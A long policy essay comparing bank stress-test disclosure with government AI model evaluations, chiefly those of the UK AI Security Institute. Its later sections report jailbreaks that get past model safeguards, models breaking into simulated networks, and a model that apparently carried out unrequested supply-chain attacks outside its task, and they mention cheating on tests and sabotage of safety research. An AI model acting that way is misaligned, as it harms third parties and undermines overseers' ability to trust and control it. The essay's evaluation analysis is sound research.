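A manager who knows that investors will see a test result may try to improve the result and neglect the bank. Goldstein and Sapra drew on a model by Sapra and three other economists, in which a firm's managers choose between two projects. The long-term project is worth more overall, but the short-term one pays sooner. Investors can see the firm's income but not which project produced it. If the firm reports its results only at the end, managers choose the long-term project. If it also reports halfway through, a good early figure raises the share price, and managers whose shareholders want to sell soon may choose the short-term project. In that case, more frequent reporting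 makes the share price more accurate but reduces the firm's value.

A bank could likewise buy the kinds of assets that do well in the supervisor's test, or sell other assets at a loss just before the test. Goldstein and Sapra compared this to students seeing sample questions that closely resemble the exam. They advised supervisors to keep the full details of their models secret and to consider publishing only aggregate results, which no bank can improve much by itself.

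*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2017) challenged the advice to keep stress-test models secret. A bank that does not know how the supervisor will treat a loan may decide not to make it, even when the loan would be good for society. Leitner and Williams found that when the supervisor can choose the minimum standard for passing, it does better to reveal the model if it is sufficiently uncertain about what the banks are like. The case for publishing a test does not settle whether to publish its results, or vice versa.

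Publication can also reduce what bank supervisors learn from traders. Supervisors watch share prices, which reflect the research of many traders. In November 2008, for example, US authorities rescued Citigroup after its share price collapsed. Traders do this research because they can profit from knowing more than others, so they have less reason to do it when a detailed official report takes away some of that advantage. Goldstein and Sapra concluded that disclosure is clearly beneficial only when it covers matters that traders know little about.

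*Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (Prescott, 2008) makes the argument that matters most for AI, which is that publishing supervisory information raises the cost of collecting it. Supervisors get much of their information from the banks. If a bank knows that investors will eventually read what it tells its examiners, it has a stronger reason to hide its problems, and the supervisor has to spend more to find them.

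Prescott also explained why regulators forbid banks to reveal their own ratings. If banks could choose, those with the best ratings would publish them, and investors would assume that the others had something to hide. Banks with fairly good ratings would then publish theirs to avoid suspicion, and so on down the scale. Letting banks publish thus has the same effect as requiring supervisors to publish. An article from the Richmond Fed limited the argument to routine examinations. It accepted that supervisors had to publish the 2009 stress test results, because that test was meant to give investors confidence.

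*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), a reply to Prescott, pointed out that banks have reasons to mislead their supervisors even when ratings stay secret, and that Prescott's analysis leaves out the benefits of market discipline. Where those benefits exist, it recommended publishing the information and raising the penalties for banks that give false or incomplete answers. This is a good solution for a supervisor who can impose penalties. The reply also noted that there is little research on the costs and benefits of publishing more of what examiners find.

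*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, models the drawbacks of both secrecy and publication. In the model, a supervisor who keeps results confidential can get banks to tell the truth, but only by being lenient when they admit to problems. Creditors know this and charge the banks more. A supervisor who publishes results has to spend more on monitoring and sets capital requirements that are too high and less closely matched to each bank's risks.

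The paper's model predicts that publishing is the better policy when the supervisor's own model is relatively inaccurate, presumably because a supervisor who cannot easily catch a lie has to be very lenient to hear the truth. That leniency is the danger of keeping imprecise results secret, whereas the advice to publish only precise results addresses the danger that readers will overreact to imprecise ones. AI evaluations are often imprecise, so it matters a lot which of these problems AI testers face.

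### Would a developer still let the government in?

Prescott assumed that the supervisor could at least enter the bank, but an AI developer that grants access voluntarily can also refuse it. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer gains 10 from letting a government test its model, because the testers will find faults that its own staff missed. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance of an adverse finding. If the government publishes the result with the developer's name, an adverse finding would cost the developer 50 in lost customers and bad press. The expected cost is 15 (30% of 50), which is more than the gain of 10, so the developer refuses. If the government publishes only an anonymised result, an adverse finding would still cost the developer 20, perhaps because some customers will guess whose model it was. The expected cost is then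 6, so the developer accepts.

The government that insisted on naming the model ends up with nothing to publish and, perhaps worse, no private finding to act on.

When an adverse finding costs 50, a developer accepts the test only if it thinks the chance of one is below 20%. Developers who are confident in their models would agree to the test and worried ones would refuse, so the published results would make the industry look safer than it is.

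Anonymity protects a developer only if readers cannot identify the model. Suppose the developer loses 20 from an adverse finding if the model stays anonymous, and the full 50 if readers identify it. The developer would then refuse if it thought the chance of being identified was above about 44%. Readers may be able to identify a model despite its code name, because only a few companies make the most capable models and readers can compare the scores with those that developers publish themselves.

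The government can change the sums without giving up on names:

- It can publish a list of developers that refused. If a refusal costs the developer 8 in suspicion, refusing is worse than accepting, which has an expected net cost of 5. This is Prescott's point about silence put to use.
- It can let the developer fix a fault before the result comes out. If that lowers the cost of a named adverse finding from 50 to 30, the expected cost falls to 9 and the developer accepts.
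- It can make the test worth more, for example by requiring it for government contracts. Any gain above 15 is enough.
- It can make the test compulsory, as the European Commission can for general-purpose models. The developer then has no decision to make, although it can still be unhelpful.

None of this arises for an open-weight model that is already public.

Goldstein and Sapra mostly ignored the harm disclosure does to a firm by helping its competitors, reasoning that the competitors gain roughly what the firm loses. The same could be true of much of the 50 in the example, since customers who leave one developer will often go to another. A government that cares about society as a whole could reasonably disregard such losses if it could compel testing. When access is voluntary, it has to take them into account, because the developer that bears the loss also decides whether the test happens.

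The example simplifies the decision to a single choice by a developer that can quantify its risks. Real developers may accept a bad deal to stay on good terms with a government or to avoid a law that would compel them, and only their actual behavior can show how much being named deters them.

### Which arguments carry over to AI

The arguments about runs mostly do not carry over to AI models. A bank can fail because its creditors expect it to, but an AI model works no worse for its remaining users when half of them leave. A bad result might make it harder for a developer to raise money, but a government that tests models for cyber or biological risks has no obvious duty to protect a developer's share price. The absence of runs removes the main theoretical reason for withholding results in good times, and makes the lack of a public backstop less serious than it would be for a bank supervisor.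 A bad result might still draw attackers to a model with weak safeguards, so the advice to announce a remedy along with the bad news still makes sense, although the developer of an open-weight model may have no remedy to announce.

Developers do not pool their risks as banks do either, so publishing results would not destroy any insurance, and the case for a coarse pass disappears. Suppose the 100 banks are instead 100 AI models, of which 30 have adequate safeguards, and customers will use a model if it has an even chance of being one of the 30. A coarse pass would put 60 models into use, including 30 with weak safeguards. The investors in the bank example accepted even odds and broke even, but here some of the harm would fall on third parties who had not accepted the risk, such as a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help.

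Bank failures, like dangerous AI models, hurt third parties. The economic models favour policies that keep weak banks open because the harm comes from a bank closing. The harm from a dangerous AI model comes from people using it, so a grade that hid the difference between strong and weak safeguards would protect developers with weak safeguards instead of the people their models could harm.

The extra attention that people pay to official announcements, which can do harm in Morris and Shin's argument, may be useful when a government reports that AI models can break into company networks. Society gains if many organisations strengthen their defences at the same time, so the extra attention helps, provided the report is roughly right.

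The incentive to prepare for the test does apply to AI, because a developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the government's. The idea that official findings are most valuable where outsiders know least also applies. Independent researchers can measure how well a model writes code, but few can safely find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A government's findings on weapons would therefore add the most to public knowledge, but they may also be the most dangerous to publish.

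Prescott's argument applies more strongly to AI testing, because most AI developers can refuse to be tested, while a bank that dislikes publication can only be less candid. Even if results stay secret, a testing body that depends on developers for access has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders who never see its findings cannot tell whether it is.

Publishing also puts the testing body's reputation at risk. Bank supervisors keep their legal powers after an embarrassing mistake, but AISI and CAISI rely much more on trust. If either publishes a reassuring result and the model then causes serious harm, people will remember the result. Not publishing avoids that risk, but it also stops the tester from building a record that outsiders can check, as GAO checked the Fed's loss estimates for GMAC.

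A testing body that decides case by case whether to publish also faces the problem Bouvard and colleagues described. If it usually publishes when it is worried, readers will treat every report as an alarm and may take silence as approval. Developers will also lobby it before each decision. It could avoid this by committing in advance to publish every completed evaluation in the same form. But a developer that expects a 30% chance of an adverse finding could then no longer hope to keep that finding unpublished, and it would do better to refuse the test unless the government had also attached consequences to refusal or made the test more valuable.

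## What investors learned from published bank results

Hirtle and colleagues suspected that the 2009 stress test results mostly confirmed what investors already believed about the 19 banks. Share prices offer a way to check this, because a bank's share price should move on the day its result is published if investors learn something new from it.

### How an event study works

Bank shares also move on days when nobody publishes anything. Economists therefore estimate how a share normally moves with the market and look at what is left over. The simplest version is

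R = α + β × M

where R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's return on the same day. Economists estimate α and β for each share from a period without the event. Suppose a bank has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On a day when the market rises by 2%, the formula predicts that the bank's shares will rise by 2.4%. If they actually rise by 5.4%, the extra 3% is the abnormal return, and economists attribute it to the news. They usually add up the abnormal returns over about three days, in case the news leaks early or traders react late.

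The abnormal return also includes the effect of anything else that happens to the bank on those days. Investors react only to the part of a result they did not expect, so a bad result can raise a bank's share price if they had expected a worse one.

### The 2009 results

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied the 18 SCAP banks that had listed shares (GMAC had none). They used data from July 2006 to June 2007, before the crisis, to estimate each bank's normal returns, then measured abnormal returns over the three days around each of four events.

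| Event in 2009 | Nine banks that turned out to be short of capital | Nine banks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test, 10 February | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Clarification of its purpose, 23–25 February | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Publication of the method, 24 April | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Publication of the results, 7 May | +12.8% | +3.1% |

These averages give every bank equal weight. Giving larger banks more weight shrinks the two big gains to 16.8% and 10.1% and turns the fall in April into a small rise.

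The clarification was the biggest event. Over those three days the Treasury published the terms of its capital backstop, and Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks. Regulators had not yet tested any banks, but those that later fell short gained about a quarter in value, while the value of the others barely changed. Investors must already have had a good idea of which banks were weak.

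In May the same banks gained again when the results showed they were short of capital, probably because the total shortfall was $75 billion and forecasters had expected $100 billion to $200 billion.

The economists then asked whether the size of each bank's shortfall was new information to investors. They used the February gains as a stand-in for investors' expectations, reasoning that the banks that gained most from the reassurance were the ones investors had worried about most. After allowing for those expectations, they found that banks with larger shortfalls had lower returns in May. They concluded that investors had worked out which banks would fall short but not by how much. The published version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), reached the same conclusion.

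The conclusion depends heavily on the stand-in. Without it, the size of the shortfall explained almost none of the variation in the banks' May returns. With it, the model explained about 62%, but much of that probably comes from the February gains. Very volatile shares would tend to jump on any good news, in February and again in May, whatever investors thought about the bank's capital. This possibility is difficult to rule out with only 18 banks.

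The market for credit default swaps gives the result some support. These swaps are a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, and their price, or spread, rises when lenders get nervous. After the results came out, spreads on the weaker banks fell by 59 basis points (0.59 percentage points) relative to those on the stronger ones, compared with a relative fall of 29 to 45 basis points in February. Lenders, like shareholders, had worried about more than the test's numbers, and learning what the government would do with the results calmed them.

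The releases also affected banks outside the test. Shares in the next 50 largest banks fell by 5.4% on average when the Fed published its method, or 3.0% when larger banks are given more weight. One explanation is that investors could then guess how those banks would have fared in the test.

### The European results of 2011

The 2011 European test was a harder case, because investors had already seen banks pass the 2010 test and then need rescuing. In *Supervisors as Information Producers*, Petrella and Resti (2013) tested whether investors ignored the new results. They used a sample of 96 banks and compared tested banks with untested ones, according to Bianchi's *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work*, a summary from Resti's university.

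Share prices reacted significantly to the results. Unlike in 2009, investors had not been able to anticipate them.

The EBA published historical data about each bank, in more detail than investors were used to, along with simulations of how each bank would fare in a recession. Petrella and Resti found that both mattered to investors. This distinction matters to any tester, because if investors had cared only about the historical data, the EBA could have published that and discussed the simulations privately with the banks.

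Investors also gave weight to measures of liquidity risk, the danger that a bank's lenders will stop lending to it. Dexia failed for this reason three months later. Holdings of government bonds seemed to matter when the economists looked at them alone, but not after accounting for other variables. This is surprising because investors feared a Greek default so much. Perhaps they already knew roughly which banks held the bonds.

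The Dexia case also limits what the study can show. Investors treated the 2011 results as new information, and those results included a comfortable pass for a bank that was about to fail. A share price reaction is evidence that investors believed a result, but not that the result was right.

### Whether the news wears off

The annual American tests should produce fewer surprises because investors know the date in advance, have last year's results, and can guess what the Fed will find. Early event studies of these tests had conflicting results, with significant average returns on some dates but not on others.

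Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, thought that averaging share price moves hid investors' reactions. If one bank's shares rise by 3% on its result and another's fall by 3%, the average is zero, although both results gave investors new information. They therefore measured the size of each move, regardless of direction. Their data covered nine release dates from 2009 to 2015, with 17 to 23 tested banks and 39 to 53 untested ones on each date.

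Tested banks' shares moved more than usual on all nine dates, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. Their average abnormal move over three days was 2.75%, against 2.38% for the untested banks. Trading volume also rose. Shares of banks with more debt or riskier assets moved more. Untested banks' shares also moved more if they normally moved in step with those of the tested banks, so investors seem to have learned something about the whole industry.

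Even for 2009, how unusual the reaction looks depends on the comparison period. Flannery and colleagues found that it was often not statistically significant compared with the months just before the release, because bank shares had been swinging wildly since the autumn. It looked much larger compared with the calmer months that followed. The earlier study used a pre-crisis benchmark, which also makes any move in 2009 look exceptional.

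The economists Glasserman and Tangirala had argued that the results were becoming predictable and investors' responses were fading. Flannery and colleagues agreed that the reactions were largest in 2009, but found no clear decline from 2013 to 2015. Credit default swap spreads, however, moved no more on release dates than at other times, except in 2009, so lenders apparently learned little about the risk of default.

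Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), in *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, asked why investors reacted to the results. A bank's shares might rise after a good result because the bank is safer, or because the Fed will now let it pay larger dividends. Until 2019 the Fed published two sets of results about a week apart. For the first, it assumed that each bank would pay out as much as the year before, and the results had no direct consequences. For the second, it used the banks' new payout plans, which it could block.

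One study covered up to 25 banks between 2013 and 2019. After the first release of results, a bank's shares rose about 0.22% overnight, and its credit default swap spread fell about 0.4 basis points, for each percentage point by which its lowest projected capital ratio exceeded the previous year's. In the second release, an objection from the Fed cut a bank's share price by about 2.1% but had no significant effect on its spread. The researchers took the response to the first release as evidence that investors learn something about banks' resilience even when the test has no consequences.

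That is probably right, but the amounts are tiny. A fall of 0.4 basis points is less than a hundredth of the relative fall after the 2009 results. They also had to leave out the first release of 2016, because the Brexit referendum result moved bank shares the next morning.

European results have had larger effects. *The certification role of the EU-wide stress testing exercises* (Durrani, Ongena and Ponte Marques, 2022) covers the tests of 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021, with an average of 37 listed banks in each. A bank's result had little connection with its abnormal return on the day before publication, but a clear connection on the day after in all four years. On the day after, each additional percentage point of projected capital was associated with an extra 0.34 percentage points of return. Shares in the worst-performing third of banks fell by an average of 0.8% and became more volatile,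 while shares in the best third rose by about 0.2% and became less volatile. The ECB (2022) concluded that the tests were most useful when uncertainty was high.

Routine American stress tests may now give investors less information. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, described a 2017 finding from the US government's Office of Financial Research that banks' loan-loss rates in the milder and harsher scenarios were almost perfectly correlated. Anyone who had seen one set could nearly work out the other. The Fed has since dropped the milder scenario and tests most banks only every other year. Investors still pay attention, partly because the projected losses affect capital requirements, as S&P Global (2026) noted when the June 2026 results came out.

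Investors therefore still learn something new from the results, but less than they did in 2009. Tarullo had hoped frequent releases would have this effect, so a small market reaction is not a reason to stop publishing.

### Whether official results replaced private research

Flannery and colleagues also checked Goldstein and Sapra's worry about private research, using analysts' earnings forecasts from 2006 to early 2015. All large US banks gained analysts, but those tested from 2009 gained six or seven, about four more than the others. Banks that joined the tests in 2014 gained about one extra. The forecasts did not become less accurate.

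The number of analysts is a rough measure of private research. Some analysts may have started covering these banks because the tests determined the banks' dividends, which made predicting the Fed's results valuable in itself. But if official results had made private analysis pointless, the number of analysts should not have risen.

*Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* used a different measure, disagreement between credit rating agencies about the same bank, and found that it was lower after the US results came out between 2009 and 2019. The agencies may have had better information, or they may all have started relying on the same official figures, as the theory of public signals predicts. In the second case, a mistake by the Fed would be more dangerous.

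### Did publication make banks safer?

An event study measures investors' reactions over a few days, so it cannot show what the banks did afterwards or whether supervisors became stricter or more honest.

Flannery and colleagues found no sign that tested banks significantly changed their mix of loans in response to the results, or that they lent less to one another, as the insurance argument predicts they would. They cautioned that most of the releases came in good years for banks, and that they could not see changes within a type of loan in their data, such as a shift toward riskier mortgages.

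Durrani and colleagues cite a group of studies as agreeing that stress tests reduce banks' incentives to take risks. But a bank may become more careful because supervisors are examining it closely, which would happen even if they kept the results secret. One of the studies, by Kok and colleagues, is about the "disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny".

Comparing tested with untested banks does not separate the effect of publication from the effect of testing, since the tested banks are usually the ones whose results get published. In *Gaming the Test?*, Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025) paired each of the 79 banks in the 2021 European test and the 95 in the 2023 test with a smaller bank of similar business and risk, to look for banks that made their portfolios look better around the time of the test. Even this careful comparison can only measure the effect of the whole exercise. Isolating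 the effect of publication would require banks that supervisors tested in the same way but whose results they kept secret.

The accuracy of the results is easier to check, because banks' actual profits and losses eventually become known. Guerrieri and Modugno cite work by Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, who used the European tests to estimate how sensitive each bank was to a recession. Those estimates predicted later losses relatively well, which is better evidence of a test's quality than any share price.

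Most of these economists worked for the Federal Reserve or the ECB, which help run the tests and so may have an interest in finding them informative. Petrella and Resti, who worked at universities, also found the results informative, which is some reassurance.

### Could the same method work for AI?

Some AI developers are publicly traded. Google and Microsoft have been for decades, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The press reported that Anthropic planned to list in November. Nobody appears to have published an event study of a government's AI evaluation yet.

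The July assessment of Kimi K3 also covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so an economist could calculate Z.ai's abnormal return over the days after the assessment came out. That return would be hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3 at attacking software, so investors might sell because a competitor had overtaken Z.ai, or buy because a model that is worse at hacking is less likely to attract regulation.

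A larger capital shortfall is bad for a bank's shareholders and for everyone else who depends on the bank, so the direction of a share price reaction is usually easy to interpret. A report that an AI model can break into company networks is alarming for the public but may be good news for the developer's shareholders, because it suggests that the model is very capable. The harm falls mostly on outsiders, so share prices will reflect it only as far as investors expect lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

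Investors' reactions to AI evaluations would also be harder to detect because AI testers tend to publish on one or two models at a time, while bank supervisors publish many results on one day. Suppose a developer's shares typically move by 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. Over three days, the typical unexplained move is about 5.2% (3% times the square root of three), so a reaction would have to exceed about 10% to be statistically significant at the usual level. If 18 such companies were tested at once and their unexplained moves were independent, the threshold for their average reaction would fall to about 2.4%. For a company like Google, where one model accounts for a small part of the business, the reaction would almost certainly be too small to detect.

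Customers' behaviour may be more useful to measure. The same method could compare an open-weight model's downloads after a finding is published with the number predicted by its earlier trend, which would work for developers with no listed shares. The finding would still need to come out on a date clear of other major news about the model. The Fed usually publishes its results at 4:30 p.m., half an hour after the New York Stock Exchange closes. AI testers could make the effects of their findings easier to study by announcing a release time in advance and keeping it clear of the developer's launch.

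## What the UK has published about AI models

Readers can compare the Fed's stress test results from one year to the next, but AISI's publications on AI models are harder to compare. Since it began testing in November 2023, the institute has published some results under code names, some under the models' real names, and some as trends that don't name any models.

| Published | Models | How AISI identified them | Subject | Timing |
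|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Five | Code names | Cyber, chemistry and biology, agents, safeguards | Models already public |
| 19 November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Name | Cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | 28 days after release |
| 18 December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Name | Cyber, software and AI development | 13 days after release |
| 18 December 2025 | More than 30 | Aggregate only | Everything AISI tests | Models released up to October 2025 |
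| By 14 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Name | Cyber | Within a week of the announcement |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Name | Cyber | Model already on general release |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Name | Unauthorised attacks | 25 days after the rollout began |

The last gap is measured from 3 September, when OpenAI began the rollout, according to the news agency AFP. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is the main exception to the usual practice of publishing after a model's release.

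### Five models under code names

AISI's first results came from tests in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. AISI (2024) gave five code-named language models more than 600 chemistry and biology questions that experts had written for the tests. Most models did about as well as human experts who had web search and up to an hour for each question. The best models solved more than half of the 83 hacking puzzles aimed at high-school students but made little progress on the 12 aimed at university students. Two of the models, Purple and Blue, completed 20 to 40% of short software tasks and none of the long ones, which could take a human expert more than four hours.

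The findings on safeguards were more awkward for the developers. AISI first asked harmful questions directly, then tried jailbreaks, ways of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. One model, Green, complied with up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without any jailbreak. With simple jailbreaks, every model in these tests complied at least once in five attempts for almost every question.

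Green's developer knew about the 28% because AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model. Green's customers could not find out. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that AISI declined to say which models it had tested. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that nobody outside the institute knew whether it had tested the latest versions.

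### Two reports with the United States

Six months later AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, published a joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes ran separate tests and compared the model by name with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

AISI tested the models on 47 hacking puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Experts graded each puzzle by the skill a person would need, and a model got credit if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 puzzles suited to a technical person with little or no knowledge of security, compared with 82% for the old Sonnet and 52% for GPT-4o. Of the 14 puzzles at apprentice level (one to three years of professional experience), the upgraded Sonnet solved five (36%), the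 old Sonnet four (29%) and GPT-4o none, so the two Sonnets differed by only one puzzle.

The model solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. It scored 66% against 64% on AISI's software engineering tasks, and 47% against 35% on AISI's general reasoning tasks. Both institutes also found that jailbreaks could routinely get round the safeguards on the version they tested. NIST's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, notes that this matched earlier research on other developers' models.

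Anthropic had the institutes' findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. It mentioned the testing at the time in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, but the institutes did not publish their own account until four weeks later. In the meantime, people were using a model that two governments already knew had weak safeguards.

The second joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of the 40 public challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, while the best comparison model solved 35%. On AISI's easier puzzles, o1 scored 79%, below the upgraded Sonnet's 90%. The institutes did not test safeguards this time, and the early version they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one. That early version also had trouble using software tools, so the institutes had to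 adapt their test set-up to recover from its errors.

OpenAI's system card for o1 noted that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model but did not include their results, so readers had to get them from the governments.

### Two years of tests without names

Judging by the titles and summaries in its website's dated index, AISI posted nothing about testing a particular named model for eleven months after the o1 report. It continued testing, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published at the end of 2025, drew on research into more than 30 systems.

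Its main numbers describe the best model available at each date. In late 2023 the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and two years later they completed 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete some expert-level cyber tasks, which typically need more than ten years of experience. The success rate on simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In biology, AISI had people without a scientific background write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those who used an AI model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

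AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours to break those of another model released six months later.

AISI labelled the second of these "Model B", explaining that it meant to show trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". That is a reasonable aim for a report on trends, but it left out the facts a buyer would most want. AISI wrote that some very recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks while others withstood experts for many hours, and that the difference usually depended on how much effort the company had put in. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could learn from this that the choice mattered a lot, but not which supplier to choose. AISI also did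 not name the model that first completed expert-level cyber tasks.

The figures also went out of date quickly. AISI reported in December that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months. It published that estimate in May, adding that two newer models had exceeded both trends. It is hard to know whether the three-month delay caused any harm, but organisations deciding how fast to strengthen their defences were meanwhile working from the slower figure.

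### Named reports in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because of its cyber attack capabilities. Within a week, AISI published its own assessment, describing the model as "a step up over previous frontier models" (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", a simulated company network (Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). AISI later tested Kimi K3 on the same network.

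Outsiders drew different conclusions from this report. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took it as support for Anthropic's claims. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that the question was still open because AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Both readings are fair, since AISI had confirmed that the model was unusually capable but had not settled how dangerous that made it. Anthropic's announcement alone would not have supported either reading.

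AISI's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed on 30 April. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish, on a network with no active defences. The important fact for defenders was that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*.

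Two weeks after that, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A result for a named model can therefore become outdated within five weeks, even though the name stays the same. The November 2024 report guarded against this by giving the exact dated version of each model, and later reports need to do the same so that readers can match each score to a product.

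For its September report on GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model's conduct. It gave the model cyber tasks in a full simulation and counted how often it carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the task. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim by tampering with software or a service that the victim relies on. Astra carried out these unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). As in the December tests, the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the rates are better evidence of the model's tendencies than of the risk to an ordinary customer.

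The named reports have become narrower since 2024, when each covered at least three areas. Judging by their titles and summaries, the 2026 reports are about cyber attacks or models acting against instructions, and include posts on cheating in tests and on whether models would sabotage safety research. The emphasis on cyber attacks fits the institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security", but the growing interest in misbehaviour suggests that the institute is also responding to how models behave.

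### What AISI keeps back

AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety. The public is a secondary audience, and AISI can help companies fix vulnerabilities without publishing anything. The UK government expected the Trends Report to inform policy and guide its work with developers, as well as to support transparency and trust.

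AISI has given two reasons for withholding details. In the Trends Report, it withheld details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. In the joint reports, it explained that private puzzles are less likely to appear in a model's training data, where the model could learn the answers.

In May 2024, AISI published biology results for code-named models. Both joint reports named the model, and in them the institutes wrote that AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" and gave no reason. A year later, the Trends Report included a great deal of biology, none of it tied to a particular model. In all three cases, AISI published biology findings only when readers could not connect them with a product. It has not explained this pattern, but the obvious explanation is that a named score could tell someone planning an attack which model to use.

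The US institute did publish biology results in both joint reports, but its test was a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks, so the results revealed little sensitive information. The two institutes may have had the same attitude to secrecy but used different tests.

Developers see the findings before the public does, but it is unclear whether they also review or approve the text. AISI told each developer the findings on its own model in May 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI received the joint findings before their models were released. Neither joint report's account of how the institutes worked mentions the developer reading a draft or agreeing to publication. However, testing depended on agreements with the companies, which could include terms on what the institutes may publish, so an outsider cannot rule out that a developer asked for a change and got it. Each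 report could settle this by stating whether the developer had commented and whether the text changed as a result.

AISI also wrote in May 2024 that it was setting up an external panel to review its future publications. The joint reports describe staff reviewing the results and preparing the reports, but do not mention outside reviewers in that process.

### Whose models get named

AISI acknowledged in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it could not test every model that developers release. It has reported by name on only some of the models it has tested.

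By the time of the Trends Report, AISI's index listed posts devoted to five named models: the upgraded Sonnet, o1, and three Claude models whose alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) it had tested in November 2025. GPT-4o, o1-preview and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet had appeared as comparisons. AISI had therefore named eight of more than 30 models, or roughly a quarter. The share may be higher, since its research papers on testing methods may name others. Naming has become more common. For January to late October 2026, titles and summaries in the index identify seven models, compared with five for the previous two years.

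AISI tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute, according to Anthropic's model card as quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The index has no report on that test. The model's scores appeared five months after the release, when the institutes used them as a comparison for its successor.

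All seven models identified in 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Chinese developers of open-weight models. No Google model appears in the index's titles or summaries, although AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. AISI may have tested Google's models and found nothing remarkable, or it may have kept the results private. The full text of some reports may also include Google's models as comparisons. The index doesn't support the conclusion that Google's models are safer, though a reader could easily draw it after seeing several alarming reports about Anthropic and OpenAI and none about Google.

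Selection could also favour results that developers like. A company has little reason to resist publication of a report that its model is exceptionally good at hacking, because the report supports its own claims, as Willison's reaction to the Mythos Preview report shows. But AISI has also published unwelcome findings about named models, including the weak safeguards of the upgraded Sonnet and Astra's unauthorised attacks. Anthropic did not withdraw after the Sonnet report, and a year later AISI was testing a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. This is one company's response to fairly mild criticism, but it counts against the simple prediction that a developer will refuse testing once a government has named its model.

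### What an outsider can check

The 2024 joint reports are the easiest to check. The US institute's 40 challenges were public, as were 15 of AISI's 47 puzzles, and Anthropic sold access to the exact version that the report identified. AISI had also released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. A university group could have repeated much of the work, except for AISI's 32 private puzzles. AISI compared results on the public and private puzzles and found that the upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse on the private ones. This could mean that the model had seen answers to the public ones in training, though AISI cautioned that there were too few tasks to be sure.

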